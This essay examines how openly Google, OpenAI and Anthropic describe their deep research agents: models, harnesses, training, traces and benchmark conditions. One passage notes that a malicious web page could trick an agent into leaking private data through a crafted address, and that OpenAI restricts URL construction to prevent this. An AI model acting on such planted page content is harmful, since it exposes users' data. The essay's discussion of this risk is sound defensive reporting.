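# Transparency and Reproducibility of Commercial Deep Research Agents

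## Deep research agents and what it means to reproduce one

A deep research agent is a language model system that searches the web, reads what it finds and reasons over many steps, then writes a report with citations. It can go through hundreds of web pages and takes minutes, sometimes half an hour or more, whereas a chatbot usually answers in seconds. People use these agents for market analysis, literature reviews, large purchases and other work that would otherwise take hours of searching. The best-known agents are commercial products whose makers have published only part of how they work. The missing details make it harder to check an agent's test scores or build a similar agent, and how much harder depends on which details are missing.

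Google was the first of the three largest providers to launch a deep research agent. It announced Deep Research for paying Gemini users on December 11, 2024, in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024). OpenAI announced a ChatGPT feature of the same name on February 2, 2025, in *Apresentamos a deep research* (2025), the Portuguese edition of its launch post. Anthropic announced a Research mode for Claude on April 15, 2025, in *Claude takes research to new places* (2025).

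The deep research agents in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all still available in late 2026. In TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (October 23, 2026), presenter Mikah Sargent asked all three, and Perplexity's Research mode, the same question about installing a heat pump in a Sacramento home. Google also sells software developers two versions of its agent, Deep Research and the more thorough Deep Research Max, and documents them in *Gemini Deep Research agent*.

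### One question from start to finish

OpenAI included a fairly full example run in its launch post. In it, a researcher wants to start measuring "mixed-gas sorption", the uptake of several gases at once by a solid, here a glassy polymer. The researcher asks how uptake from a mixture differs from uptake of a single gas, how to predict it with a standard equation (the "dual-mode" model), and why the predictions go wrong. The agent may use only open sources as of October 1, 2024. OpenAI says the run saved four hours of work.

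That question is detailed enough to research immediately, but many aren't, so ChatGPT takes two steps before the research begins. OpenAI describes them for developers in *Deep research*. A smaller model (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's example) first asks the user about goals, preferences and constraints. It then turns the question and the answers into a longer, more exact prompt for the research model. Developers who call the research model directly get neither step unless they build it themselves. The same question can therefore reach the same model as a different prompt, depending on whether the user sends it through ChatGPT or directly.

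The agent then writes a plan. Google's agent has shown users a plan to revise or approve since its launch, and OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes a similar step.

This run involves two of the parts that a company could disclose. The *base model* is the general-purpose language model the agent is built on, in this case an early version of OpenAI's o3. The *harness* is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, any additional model instances, and the rules for when to stop. The clarifying questions and the rewritten prompt are part of the harness.

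OpenAI gave o3 *extra training* on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI credits this training with the agent's ability to make multi-step plans, back out of dead ends and react to what it finds.

The record of the sorption run lists nine searches and 17 browsing actions. After the first search, the model picks an article from MDPI, noting that the publisher's results are probably open access. It reads through the sections for the constants in the dual-mode equation, but finds that equations 3 and 4 may be images, which it can't read as text. It considers trying the PDF, and checks whether a 1980 paper is the earlier source it needs. Some steps are unproductive, as when it considers a link to equations for superconducting cables.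 Late in the run, it notes that different sets of constants can fit the same measurements. This becomes one of the more useful warnings in the report, that two sets that fit the single-gas data almost equally well can give very different predictions for a mixture.

The model searches and reads pages by calling functions known as *tools*. OpenAI's agent also has a Python tool for analysing data and drawing charts. The search tool relies on a *search backend*, the index and ranking system that answers the agent's queries. The backend's effects can look like the model's own judgement. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic's engineering article about Claude Research, reports that early versions kept choosing content farms, pages written to rank high in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Human testers noticed the problem, and Anthropic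 reduced it by adding advice on source quality to the prompts. Somebody who saw only the finished reports couldn't have told whether the model, the prompts or the ranking was at fault.

Nine searches is few compared with Google's current developer agent. Google estimates that the agent makes about 80 queries for a typical task, and that the Max version makes up to about 160 for a demanding one.

Near the end of the sorption run, the model chooses its citations, symbol names and section order. The report gives equations for one gas and for two, and explains that gases in a mixture compete for the same sites, so the polymer generally takes up less of each gas than it would if that gas were alone. Other designs handle citation separately. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent gives parts of the question to *subagents*, separate model instances that search in parallel. It decides whether their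 findings are enough or another round is needed, then passes the report to a citation agent, which matches claims to places in the documents.

A run's *trace* is the record of its queries, opened pages, executed code and reasoning. OpenAI published a partial trace for the sorption question. It marks each search and browsing action but omits the queries and page addresses. The first-person notes between these actions, each a sentence or two long, look like *reasoning summaries*, which are shortened accounts that a company shows in place of the model's full reasoning.

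### Transparency about the design, the run and the results

A company can be open about its agent's design, a single run, or test results without being open about the other two.

Design transparency covers the parts of the system that stay the same from one question to the next: the base model, the extra training, the harness, the tools and the search backend. Anthropic's article describes some of these parts. For example, it gives a rule of thumb from the lead agent's prompt that finding a simple fact takes one agent and three to ten tool calls, while complex research might use more than ten subagents.

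Run transparency means access to the trace for a particular question. A user needs the trace to find out why a report missed an obvious source, because knowing the agent's design isn't enough. When users complained that Claude Research was failing to find obvious information, Anthropic's engineers had access to the entire design but couldn't tell why it was failing until they added full tracing.

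Result transparency means that readers can tell which questions a score covers, which version of the agent answered them, how many attempts it had, what help it got, and who or what graded the answers. Anthropic is much less open about its results. It reports that Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. It has published an outline of the architecture behind that figure but not the test questions, so nobody outside the company can work out how far the advantage would carry over to other questions.

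Companies also report scores on public tests, and three of these recur:

- GAIA is a public set of real-world questions at three levels of difficulty, which call for reasoning, web browsing, tool use and the ability to handle more than text.
- BrowseComp tests whether a browsing agent can locate information that is hard to find.
- Humanity's Last Exam had, in early 2025, more than 3,000 expert-level multiple-choice and short-answer questions in over 100 subjects, from linguistics to aerospace.

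Even on a public test, the conditions matter a good deal. OpenAI reported 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam for its agent, a record at the time, against 13.0% for the next model in its table. But only the agent had a browser and Python. The gap reflects the model, its extra training and its tools, and readers can't separate their effects. To its credit, OpenAI discloses this difference in tools in a note under the table.

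The kinds of transparency can conflict, as they did when OpenAI reported its GAIA results. OpenAI found that answers to the test had leaked widely online, so it blocked several websites during testing. This was a sensible precaution, but the post doesn't list the sites, and anyone who repeats the test with a different blocklist is testing the agent under slightly different conditions. OpenAI also published part of a run on one GAIA question, about a 2012 article in the journal *Scientific Reports*, but withheld the remaining steps and the answer to protect the benchmark. Publishing the full trace would have told readers more about the run but made the benchmark less useful for later tests.

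All three benchmarks have answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. A long report has no single correct form, so developers grade it with a *rubric*, a list of criteria. Anthropic had a language model score each report on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. A second team that wants to repeat this measurement also needs the judge model and its instructions.

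### Three senses of "reproduce"

*Repeating a score* means running the same system on the same test and getting the same score, within the variation expected from chance. The tester needs continued access to the same version and must know the test conditions, but doesn't need to know the system's design. Chance affects agents more than ordinary software because, as Anthropic points out, agents take different paths on different runs even when the prompts are identical. The score also depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI's agent averaged 67.36% on GAIA with one attempt per question, and 72.57% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts.

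Running each question several times is affordable, though not cheap. Google estimates that a typical task on its standard agent costs $1 to $3, so running 300 questions five times each would cost $1,500 to $4,500. Keeping everything else constant between runs is harder. The usual method is to use a *snapshot*, a dated, fixed version of a model or of a collection of web pages. Google includes a date, April 2026, in the names of its two agent versions, so testers can at least report which one they used. But the agent still searches the live web, whose pages change over time.

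*Rebuilding the design* means constructing a new system with the same parts in the same arrangement. This depends on design transparency, and a rebuild can be more or less complete. A team might copy the workflow of planning, searching and writing but use a different model. It might also redo the training or build a substitute for the search backend. A rebuild can be faithful to the design and still score well below the original if its base model is weaker.

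*Matching the performance* means reaching the same score by any method. A team needs only a public test and a published score to aim at, not knowledge of how the original works, so a match is poor evidence that the two agents work the same way. Anthropic found that the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an agent used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. OpenAI likewise found that its agent passed more of OpenAI's expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls. A rival may therefore reach the same score just by letting its agent search for longer. An open project that matches a commercial agent on GAIA has not necessarily rebuilt that agent or matched it on other tests.

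### Two hard cases

A research model is *open-weight* if anyone can download its parameters, or weights, but the developer keeps the training data secret. A *fully open* system also has public training data, code and training environment. Testers have about the best chance of repeating an open-weight model's score if the developer also releases the harness and a stored set of web pages to search, because nobody can alter or withdraw files that testers have already downloaded. If the developer releases only the weights, testers have to guess at the prompts and the search tool, and they may never get the published score.

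Outsiders can run the finished model and train it further, but without the original training data they can't rebuild it from scratch or test which behaviours disappear when part of that data is left out. The secrecy around the data also casts some doubt on the model's score, even if the score is repeatable. Blocking websites during a test, as OpenAI did with GAIA, stops an agent from looking up leaked answers but not from using answers it absorbed in training. Outsiders have no direct way to check for those, so they could reproduce the score and still not know whether the model found the answers during the test or had already learned them.

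The other case is a product with public prompts and a model that keeps changing, and Claude Research comes close to this. Anthropic has published example prompts from the system, but its help page, *Use research on Claude*, doesn't identify the model that runs it. When Anthropic updates the system, it gradually moves traffic from the old version to the new one while both keep running, so two people who ask the same question at the same time may be using different agents. Anthropic also warns that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably alter the subagents' behaviour.

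The models behind the other two products have certainly changed. In *Gemini Deep Research*, Google traces its agent from Gemini 1.5 Pro through Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to Gemini 3. ChatGPT's agent began on o3, gained a lighter version built on o4-mini, and moved to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls*. OpenAI's help page now promises "the latest models" without naming them. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 for ordinary chats in its *ChatGPT release notes* on October 7, 2026, the entry didn't mention deep research, so a tester can't tell from it whether a score from September still applies. Users can pick an older model for a research task in ChatGPT, as long as OpenAI keeps that model available.

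A score for a product like this stops being repeatable when the model changes, and outsiders may not know when that happened. The public prompts are still partly useful because a developer can use them to rebuild the workflow around another model, but they don't account for all of the performance. Anthropic found that performance improved more from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 than from doubling the number of tokens the older model could use. Another team can still match the product, but only as it was at a particular time, so a claim to have matched it needs a date and, if the company discloses it, the name of the model.

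## What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their designs

Researchers who build or test deep research agents often complain that companies reveal little about how their commercial products work. *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how people and agents can do research together, calls the implementation details of the prominent systems "proprietary and undisclosed". *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research* (2025) says more mildly that OpenAI and Google reveal limited internal details, which restricts technical comparison. Neither passage covers Claude Research, which Anthropic described at length in June 2025.

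Of the three companies, Anthropic has published the most about its harness, OpenAI about its training, and Google about what a typical run uses and costs.

### Anthropic

According to Anthropic, the lead agent in Claude Research starts by planning its approach and saving the plan to memory. Otherwise, it could lose the plan during a long run, because the model can take in only 200,000 tokens of text at once (its context window) and the system cuts off anything beyond that.

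The lead agent then writes a task description for each subagent. Anthropic found that these descriptions have to be specific. When the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. A good description gives the subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits.

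Anthropic's lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each of them uses three or more tools in parallel. Anthropic reports that these two changes cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. It prompts the agents to start with short, broad queries and then narrow down. Subagents judge the quality of each result, look for gaps and refine the next query. The lead agent waits for all subagents to finish before continuing, so it can't redirect one midway, and one slow subagent can delay the run.

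Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes launched 50 subagents for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules to the lead agent's prompt for matching effort to difficulty. A task of medium difficulty, such as a direct comparison, might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 tool calls each. Other developers can copy rules like these almost directly.

Anthropic has also put example prompts in its Cookbook, a public collection of code and prompts for developers. A personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, lists three prompt files there, one each for the lead agent, the subagents and the citation agent. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the passage that encourages parallel tool use, and wrote that nothing else he had seen on multi-agent design was anywhere near as practical. Because Anthropic calls the prompts examples, they may differ from the ones in the product.

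Anthropic's article doesn't reproduce the tool descriptions that Claude Research uses, which is a less obvious gap. An agent chooses a tool by reading a short description of what it does, and a bad description can send the agent in the wrong direction. Anthropic built an agent that tried out a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Without the descriptions, a team could copy the prompts and still end up with a slower agent.

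Anthropic's test results are harder to use than its design advice. Its best-known result is that a team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. In one example, the task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by splitting the job among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This task is close to ideal for parallel work. Anthropic acknowledges that the design works best on questions with many independent parts and is poorly suited to tasks where the agents must share all their context or depend heavily on one another.

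Anthropic doesn't give the two scores behind the 90.2% or the number of questions in the test. If the figure is a relative gain and the maximum score is 100, the single agent could have scored anything up to about 53. Anthropic began development with about 20 queries. A result from so few would be quite uncertain, but Anthropic may have used a larger set for this comparison.

It's also unclear how much of the gain from multi-agent systems comes from dividing the work. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help apply enough tokens to a task, citing its finding that token use explained 80% of the variance in BrowseComp performance. Measuring the benefit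 of dividing the work would require giving a single agent as many tokens as a multi-agent system, and Anthropic doesn't report doing so.

The 80% figure describes a statistical association, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared individual runs, different settings or different models. Outsiders therefore can't use it to predict how much an agent would improve with twice the tokens. The 15-fold figure is more useful because it gives other developers a rough idea of the budget they'd need. It also explains why Anthropic recommends multi-agent systems only for tasks valuable enough to justify the expense.

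The biggest omissions from Anthropic's account are the search backend, the questions in the internal test and whether the models were specially trained for research. Anthropic says it corrected the early agents' behaviour mainly through prompts. It is reasonable to guess from this that Claude Research runs on ordinary Claude models, but Anthropic doesn't confirm it.

The article is also getting old. In February 2026 it still described Claude 4 models and carried no update note. Some of its rules, such as those meant to stop the lead agent from launching too many subagents, may be unnecessary for newer models. Anthropic also expected that letting the lead agent and subagents work at the same time would eventually be worth the added complexity, so the lead agent in the current product may no longer wait for each group of subagents to finish.

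### OpenAI

OpenAI has published less about its harness than Anthropic has, but more about training. The main source is OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 25, 2025), which covers the early version of o3 used in the first agent. A system card is a developer's description of a model's training, safety tests and safeguards.

OpenAI created new datasets of browsing tasks and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning. The model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files, use its Python tool, and reason through many websites to find a specific fact or write a full report.

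OpenAI's training tasks ranged from those with a known correct answer to open-ended ones with a rubric. A question about the date of a law would be the first kind, and a request for a market report would be the second. Another model reasoned about each response before grading it against the correct answer or rubric. OpenAI also reused safety data from the training of o1, its first reasoning model, and added safety data about browsing.

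OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), calls the method "end-to-end reinforcement learning" and says OpenAI used the same methods for o1. "End-to-end" usually means that the training rewards the outcome of a whole attempt without prescribing each step, so the model has to learn when to search again and when to give up on a lead. Another team can't reproduce this behaviour just by copying prompts, although it could reproduce much of Anthropic's workflow that way.

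OpenAI hasn't published most of what a team would need to repeat the training, including the datasets, the number of tasks, the rubrics, how it turned grades into rewards, and how much computing it used. The rubrics alone could make a large difference, because a grader that rewards long lists of citations would produce a different agent from one that checks whether each source supports the claim beside it.

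The system card also describes restrictions in the harness. OpenAI doesn't let the agent construct web addresses or visit arbitrary ones, because a malicious page could otherwise trick it into leaking private data through an address. The Python tool has no internet access. The card also mentions a blocklist but doesn't give its entries. These restrictions exist for safety, but they also affect what the agent can find. An open copy without them might reach pages that OpenAI's agent can't, which could raise or lower its test scores.

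In ChatGPT, a smaller model asks clarifying questions and rewrites the prompt before the research starts. OpenAI gives sample instructions for both steps in its developer guide.

The sample instructions for rewriting are quite detailed. They tell the smaller model to:

- include every detail that the user gave
- treat anything the user left out as open, without guessing
- write in the first person, as if the user were speaking
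- ask for tables where these would help
- prefer original papers to surveys for scientific questions, and official sites to blogs written for search engines for products and travel.

The last of these instructions could noticeably change a report. If an agent cites a manufacturer's site and ignores independent reviews, the cause might be a line in the rewritten prompt rather than the research model itself. But these are samples for developers, and OpenAI doesn't say that ChatGPT uses the same wording. It describes the smaller model only as one "like gpt-4.1", and the sample code now uses GPT-5.6 for the same job.

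OpenAI has also published larger examples. *Deep Research API with the Agents SDK* (Alwell and Jain, 2025) shows developers how to build single-agent and multi-agent systems around the research model. Customers could build these systems, but the examples aren't evidence that ChatGPT's own agent uses subagents.

Most of OpenAI's account describes the first version of the product. When the agent moved to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, OpenAI updated the launch post with new features, such as limiting searches to trusted sites and interrupting a run, but didn't mention the model or any new training. In September 2026, it added deep research to two related products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, and didn't name a model in the release notes either.

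OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the June 2025 snapshots of its two research models, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research. These were the closest versions developers had to the one in the system card. The description of the training is still public, but it is much harder to compare with the model's behaviour without those snapshots.

### Google

Two Google DeepMind managers, Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), write in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* that Google's agent works in a loop in which it "formulates queries, reads results, identifies knowledge gaps, and searches again". Developers can revise the agent's plan over several rounds, much as Gemini app users can, but Google leaves this option off by default. A tester who uses the developer version may therefore skip a step that ordinary users see.

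Google's documentation gives developers estimates of what a run uses, shown below for the two current versions. Cached input is text the system has already processed and can reuse.

| Estimate per task | Deep Research | Deep Research Max |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Typical, moderate analysis | Extensive due diligence or market analysis |
| Search queries | About 80 | Up to about 160 |
| Input tokens | About 250,000 | Up to about 900,000 |
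| Cached share of input | 50–70% | 50–70% |
| Output tokens | About 60,000 | Up to about 80,000 |
| Cost | $1–3 | $3–7 |

These numbers also suggest that the standard agent runs many searches in a single step, condenses what it finds, or divides the work among models that don't all read the same text. Suppose instead that it ran its 80 searches one at a time, and that the model reread everything found so far after each search. If each search added *r* tokens, the model would read *r* × (1 + 2 + ... + 80) = 3,240*r* tokens in total. To stay within 250,000, each search could add only about 77 tokens, or a few sentences, which is too little for serious research. This inference depends on rough estimates, and Google doesn't explain exactly how it counts the tokens.

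Parts of Google's account of the first version fit this inference. Google trained Gemini models to break a question into smaller tasks and decide which can run at the same time. A task manager keeps a shared record for the "planner and task models", so the system can recover from a failed step without restarting the run. At each step, the model looks for missing information and contradictions, and weighs thoroughness against the computation required and the user's waiting time. When it has enough material, it writes the report and criticises its draft, sometimes more than once.

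Google combines a one-million-token context window with retrieval-augmented generation, which stores text outside the model and fetches relevant passages when needed, to keep track of hundreds of pages. In *How Deep Research Works*, a Google DeepMind conference talk, Selvan and Sridhar (2025) discuss storing the agent's notes this way and taking into account how recent the notes are.

Google has outlined a system with a planner and workers, which seems broadly similar to Anthropic's. But it hasn't said how many task models a run uses, what instructions they get or what rule ends the research. A developer building a similar system would have to invent all of these. It's also unclear how much of the first version remains in the current one.

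Google has published little about training. Haas and Basu Mallick name Gemini 3 Pro as the core of the December 2025 agent and say that Google trained it specifically to reduce hallucinations (invented claims) and improve its reports. They add that Google scaled up "multi-step reinforcement learning for search", but they don't describe the tasks or how Google graded the attempts. OpenAI at least outlines both.

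In April 2026 Google replaced this agent with the current pair. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model behind both. The Max version uses more computation per run to reason, search and refine its report. Google also taught the agents to consult more varied sources and weigh conflicting evidence, though Haas and Tadepalli don't explain how.

Google is more specific about tools than Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't disclose which search service their agents use. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* lists Google Search and a tool called URL Context as the agent's default tools. Outsiders still don't know how Google ranks results for the agent. Haas and Basu Mallick mention "vastly improved web search" that lets the agent go deeper into websites, but don't explain what changed.

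Google has released only some of the tests on which it reports results. Haas and Tadepalli compare the April 2026 agent with its predecessor on an internal test with experts, which Google hasn't released. Haas and Basu Mallick report that the December 2025 agent scored 66.1% on DeepSearchQA, Google's public set of 900 hand-written tasks in 17 fields that require an agent to find a complete set of answers. Outsiders can give these tasks to other agents, which they can't do with Anthropic's internal test.

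The documentation also shows that a dated name doesn't fully identify a system. Google offers an agent named deep-research-preview-04-2026 through two services for developers. The Gemini service limits a run to 60 minutes and allows follow-up questions about the report, while Google Cloud's version has a 120-minute limit and doesn't allow follow-ups. A tester would need to report both the agent's name and the service they used.

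The April 2026 announcement names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model that does the research. Google's sample code in the Gemini documentation sends follow-up questions about a finished report to Gemini 4 Argon, so a reader might mistakenly conclude that Gemini 4 Argon did the research.

### Errors in academic accounts

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which the AI developer StepFun published about its own research agent, seems to misidentify the model behind OpenAI's agent. It states that OpenAI's agent "combines the o3-mini reasoning model with multi-step web exploration", but OpenAI's system card names an early version of o3 as the research model. ChatGPT uses o3-mini only to summarise the research model's reasoning. StepFun may have confused the two roles, though it doesn't give a source for its description.

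StepFun also credits OpenAI's agent with "asynchronous task management". The phrase is very close to Google's description of its own task manager, and OpenAI's system card and launch post don't describe such a component. StepFun may mean only that OpenAI's agent works in the background while the user does something else, which is true.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* makes a more serious error when it classifies the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agents as "workflow-based" systems. It describes these systems as general models that can do research because of the software around them, and contrasts them with models that learned research skills through end-to-end training. By OpenAI's own account, its agent belongs in the second group. Google's agent doesn't fit neatly in either, since Google describes both a workflow and special training. Claude Research fits the first group best, but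 the label is still misleading because StepFun describes these workflows as predefined and hardcoded, while Anthropic's lead agent decides during the run how to divide the work and whether to do more research.

This affects what readers can conclude from StepFun's results. StepFun argues that better research agents depend less on assembling external parts than on training the model itself. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 61.42 on the public ResearchRubrics test, roughly level with the OpenAI and Google agents. If OpenAI's agent were o3-mini inside a fixed workflow, this would be good evidence that training can replace a workflow. But OpenAI had also trained its agent end to end, so the result is much weaker evidence about the value of training compared with workflows. It still shows that a fairly small model can compete on this test.

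Other researchers have tried to infer an agent's design from its behaviour. *ReportBench* (2025), a test based on academic survey papers, compared Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it identifies as the agent's base model. The agent cited about 32 references per report and the base model about four. The agent found 3.6% of the references used in the expert surveys, compared with 1.0% for the base model, but 14.5% of the agent's own references appeared in those surveys, compared with 26.9% of the base model's. Based on these differences and the plan and reasoning steps visible in the Gemini app, *ReportBench* judged it plausible that the product is a "multi-agent workflow or pipeline".

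The guess is consistent with Google's mention of a planner and task models, but the test results alone are weak support for it, because a single model that had learned to search for longer would also cite more sources. *ReportBench* found a similar contrast between OpenAI's agent and o3, and OpenAI attributes its agent's research skills to training, so the same behaviour can come from different designs.

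Some accounts have become outdated. In July 2025, *Interaction as Intelligence* classed the OpenAI and Google agents as "Input-Wait-Output" systems, in which the user has little control once the research begins. Since February 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to interrupt a run and change its focus or sources, so later papers that repeat the classification will be describing an older version of ChatGPT's agent.

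### What is public and what is hidden

The complaint about "little insight" applies more to Google than to Anthropic. A developer could use Anthropic's article and example prompts to rebuild a recognisable version of Claude Research as it was in mid-2025, while Google's outline leaves much more for the developer to fill in. However, Google is more open than Anthropic about the current model, the search service and the cost of a run, which all matter to anyone who wants to test the agent.

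OpenAI is somewhere in between. It gives the most informative account of training of the three, but its description of the grading method is much less useful without the tasks and rubrics. The complaint applies to all three companies when it comes to the training data and how the search backend works.

The table covers the documents discussed above. "Withheld" means that the company didn't include the information in them, whether or not it deliberately kept it secret.

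| Part of the agent | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Partly disclosed: Claude 4 models in 2025, current model unnamed | Partly disclosed: early o3 in 2025, now only "the latest models" | Disclosed for the developer agents: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Training for research | Withheld, if there was any | Partly disclosed: method, types of task and grading, but no data, rewards or scale | Partly disclosed: reinforcement learning for search, with few details |
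| Workflow | Disclosed, as of June 2025 | Partly disclosed: clarification, prompt rewriting and research | Partly disclosed: planner, task models and task manager in outline |
| Prompts | Partly disclosed: examples for the lead agent, subagents and citation agent | Partly disclosed: samples for the steps before research | Withheld |
| Tools | Partly disclosed: kinds of tool, but not their descriptions | Disclosed for developers: web search, file search, Python and outside connections | Disclosed for developers, including the defaults |
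| Search backend | Withheld | Withheld | Partly disclosed: Google Search, but not how it ranks results |
| Effort and cost per run | Partly disclosed: effort rules and token use compared with chat | Partly disclosed: 5 to 30 minutes at launch, but no typical token or query counts | Disclosed as estimates |
| Test questions | Withheld for the internal research test, apart from an example | Partly disclosed: examples from the internal expert tasks | Partly disclosed: DeepSearchQA is public, the internal expert test isn't |

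## What outsiders can see of a single run

To find out why a particular report is wrong, outsiders need the trace of the run, but they usually get only part of it. OpenAI gives developers a fairly detailed log of what the agent did. Google gives them much less, and Anthropic doesn't describe any log for users of Claude Research. None of the three companies documents a way to read the model's full reasoning.

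### Chat products and programming interfaces

ChatGPT users can follow a run's progress. Since the February redesign, they get the finished report in a full-screen viewer with a table of contents on the left and citations on the right (MacRumors, 2026). OpenAI also includes deep research activity in its Compliance API, which organisations use to keep records of their ChatGPT conversations.

Developers can see more. In a guide to its programming interface, OpenAI (2025) contrasted the interface with ChatGPT, where the research process is "abstracted away". The log that OpenAI documents for developers includes:

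- each search, with the query the model sent
- each page the model opened
- each search for a piece of text within a page
- any Python code the model ran
- calls to the developer's own files and to outside services
- summaries of the model's reasoning.

Each citation also includes the source's title and URL, and the exact passage of the report it refers to. But OpenAI's guides don't mention a list of the results each query returned. A developer would need that list to find out which results the agent passed over.

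OpenAI wrote these guides for its 2025 research models, but it uses the same output format for its other models. A developer who builds a research agent around a newer OpenAI model should therefore get a similar log.

Google's developer agent doesn't report its reasoning unless the developer turns on "thinking summaries", which are off by default. With the setting on, Google lists three kinds of update during a run (thoughts, pieces of the report, and images), with no separate kind for searches or opened pages. A developer who keeps the default settings may get only the finished report, while people using the Gemini app can also see the plan and some reasoning steps.

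Anthropic promises that Claude Research will produce a report with "easy-to-check citations", but its help page doesn't mention a record of queries or opened pages. According to Anthropic, Research also turns on extended thinking by default, so the model reasons at length before it answers. It's unclear how much of that thinking users can read, or whether they can read any of the subagents' thinking, so they can count on seeing only the report and its citations.

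Outsiders can sometimes piece together a trace that a company doesn't supply. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt traces for the ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok agents from the web pages where these products display their work. Their software separated the reasoning from the web addresses and sorted both into rounds of planning, searching and summarising. They checked the result against the original page. Their success with ChatGPT suggests that "abstracted away" was a little too strong. But Grok's page showed no planning, so they couldn't score Grok on two of their four types of error. They didn't test Claude.

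A rebuilt trace can also make an agent look worse than it is. Zhan and colleagues counted a claim as fabricated if nothing in the recorded trace supported it. By that measure, the five commercial agents fabricated between 10% and 15% of their claims on 100 questions chosen because they tend to provoke such errors. If a product displayed only some of the pages it had read, a claim from one of the missing pages would have counted as fabricated.

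### One model's summary of another's reasoning

When ChatGPT's agent launched in 2025, users saw a summary of the research model's reasoning, written by a second model, o3-mini, with its own custom prompt. A strange remark in the summary could have come from either model, and o3-mini could have left out a sentence that explained a mistake. OpenAI tested the summariser for disallowed content and other safety problems, but in describing these tests it doesn't mention whether the summaries were accurate.

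It isn't clear whether this arrangement still exists. The research model has changed, and OpenAI's current overview of the feature doesn't mention a summariser. o3-mini is almost two years old, so OpenAI has probably replaced it if it still uses a separate summariser. Developers get summaries too, but OpenAI describes these only as "internal summaries or plans generated by the model", so it's unclear which model writes them.

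Anthropic is more explicit about its own programming interface. Its documentation page *Thinking* states that a different model writes the summaries and that no setting returns the raw reasoning. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. Developers also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they must send back unchanged when the conversation continues. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas but doesn't say how it checked this. Developers pay for every token of the full reasoning, so they can estimate how much is missing by comparing the bill with the length of the summary.

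Until at least late 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and Anthropic invited customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. Some current Claude models may refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer when asked. These details apply to developers who call Claude models directly, and Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude Research handles reasoning the same way.

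### Finding the cause of one wrong sentence

A finished report can leave the origin of a quotation unclear. A Claude Research report from spring 2025 included a quotation attributed to William Higinbotham, the physicist who created the early video game *Tennis for Two*. According to Creative Collaboration's *Claude's AI research mode now runs for up to 45 minutes* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article, the quotation seemed to combine quotes from two sources, neither of which the report listed.

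An error like this could have happened in at least five ways:

- The agent never searched for Higinbotham's own words, and copied a garbled version from a page about something else.
- The agent searched for the right thing, but the search backend ranked the original sources too low.
- The original sources were in the results, but the agent relied on the short extracts there and never opened the pages.
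- The agent opened both sources and ran the two quotes together.
- A subagent copied both quotes correctly, but the sources and the break between the quotes got lost when it reported to the lead agent.

The model could also have written the quotation from memory. The article notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to invent plausible quotes even outside Research mode. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) adds other possibilities, such as the agent stopping before it has enough evidence or losing track of the task as text accumulates during a long run.

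The table compares what four kinds of record could reveal about the first five causes. The record in the first column is all that Anthropic promises users of Claude Research.

| Cause | Report with citations | OpenAI's developer log | Google's thought summaries | Complete internal trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad query | No | Yes | Only if a summary mentions it | Yes |
| Poor ranking | No | Only a hint, from a good query that led nowhere | Unlikely | Yes, if it stores the results |
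| Page never opened | No | Partly: opened pages, but not the ones passed over | Only if a summary mentions it | Yes |
| Misreading | Partly, if the report cites the page | Yes, if the page hasn't changed | Partly | Yes, if it stores the page |
| Note lost between subagents | No | No, unless the developer built the subagents and logged their messages | Only if a summary mentions it | Yes |

Poor ranking is the hardest of these causes to detect from outside. A developer can send the same query to a public search engine, but that engine may rank pages differently from the agent's backend, and its results change over time. Zhan and colleagues left this cause out of their analysis by treating the search engine as an external source of information. Some of the errors they attribute to a model may therefore have come from poor search results.

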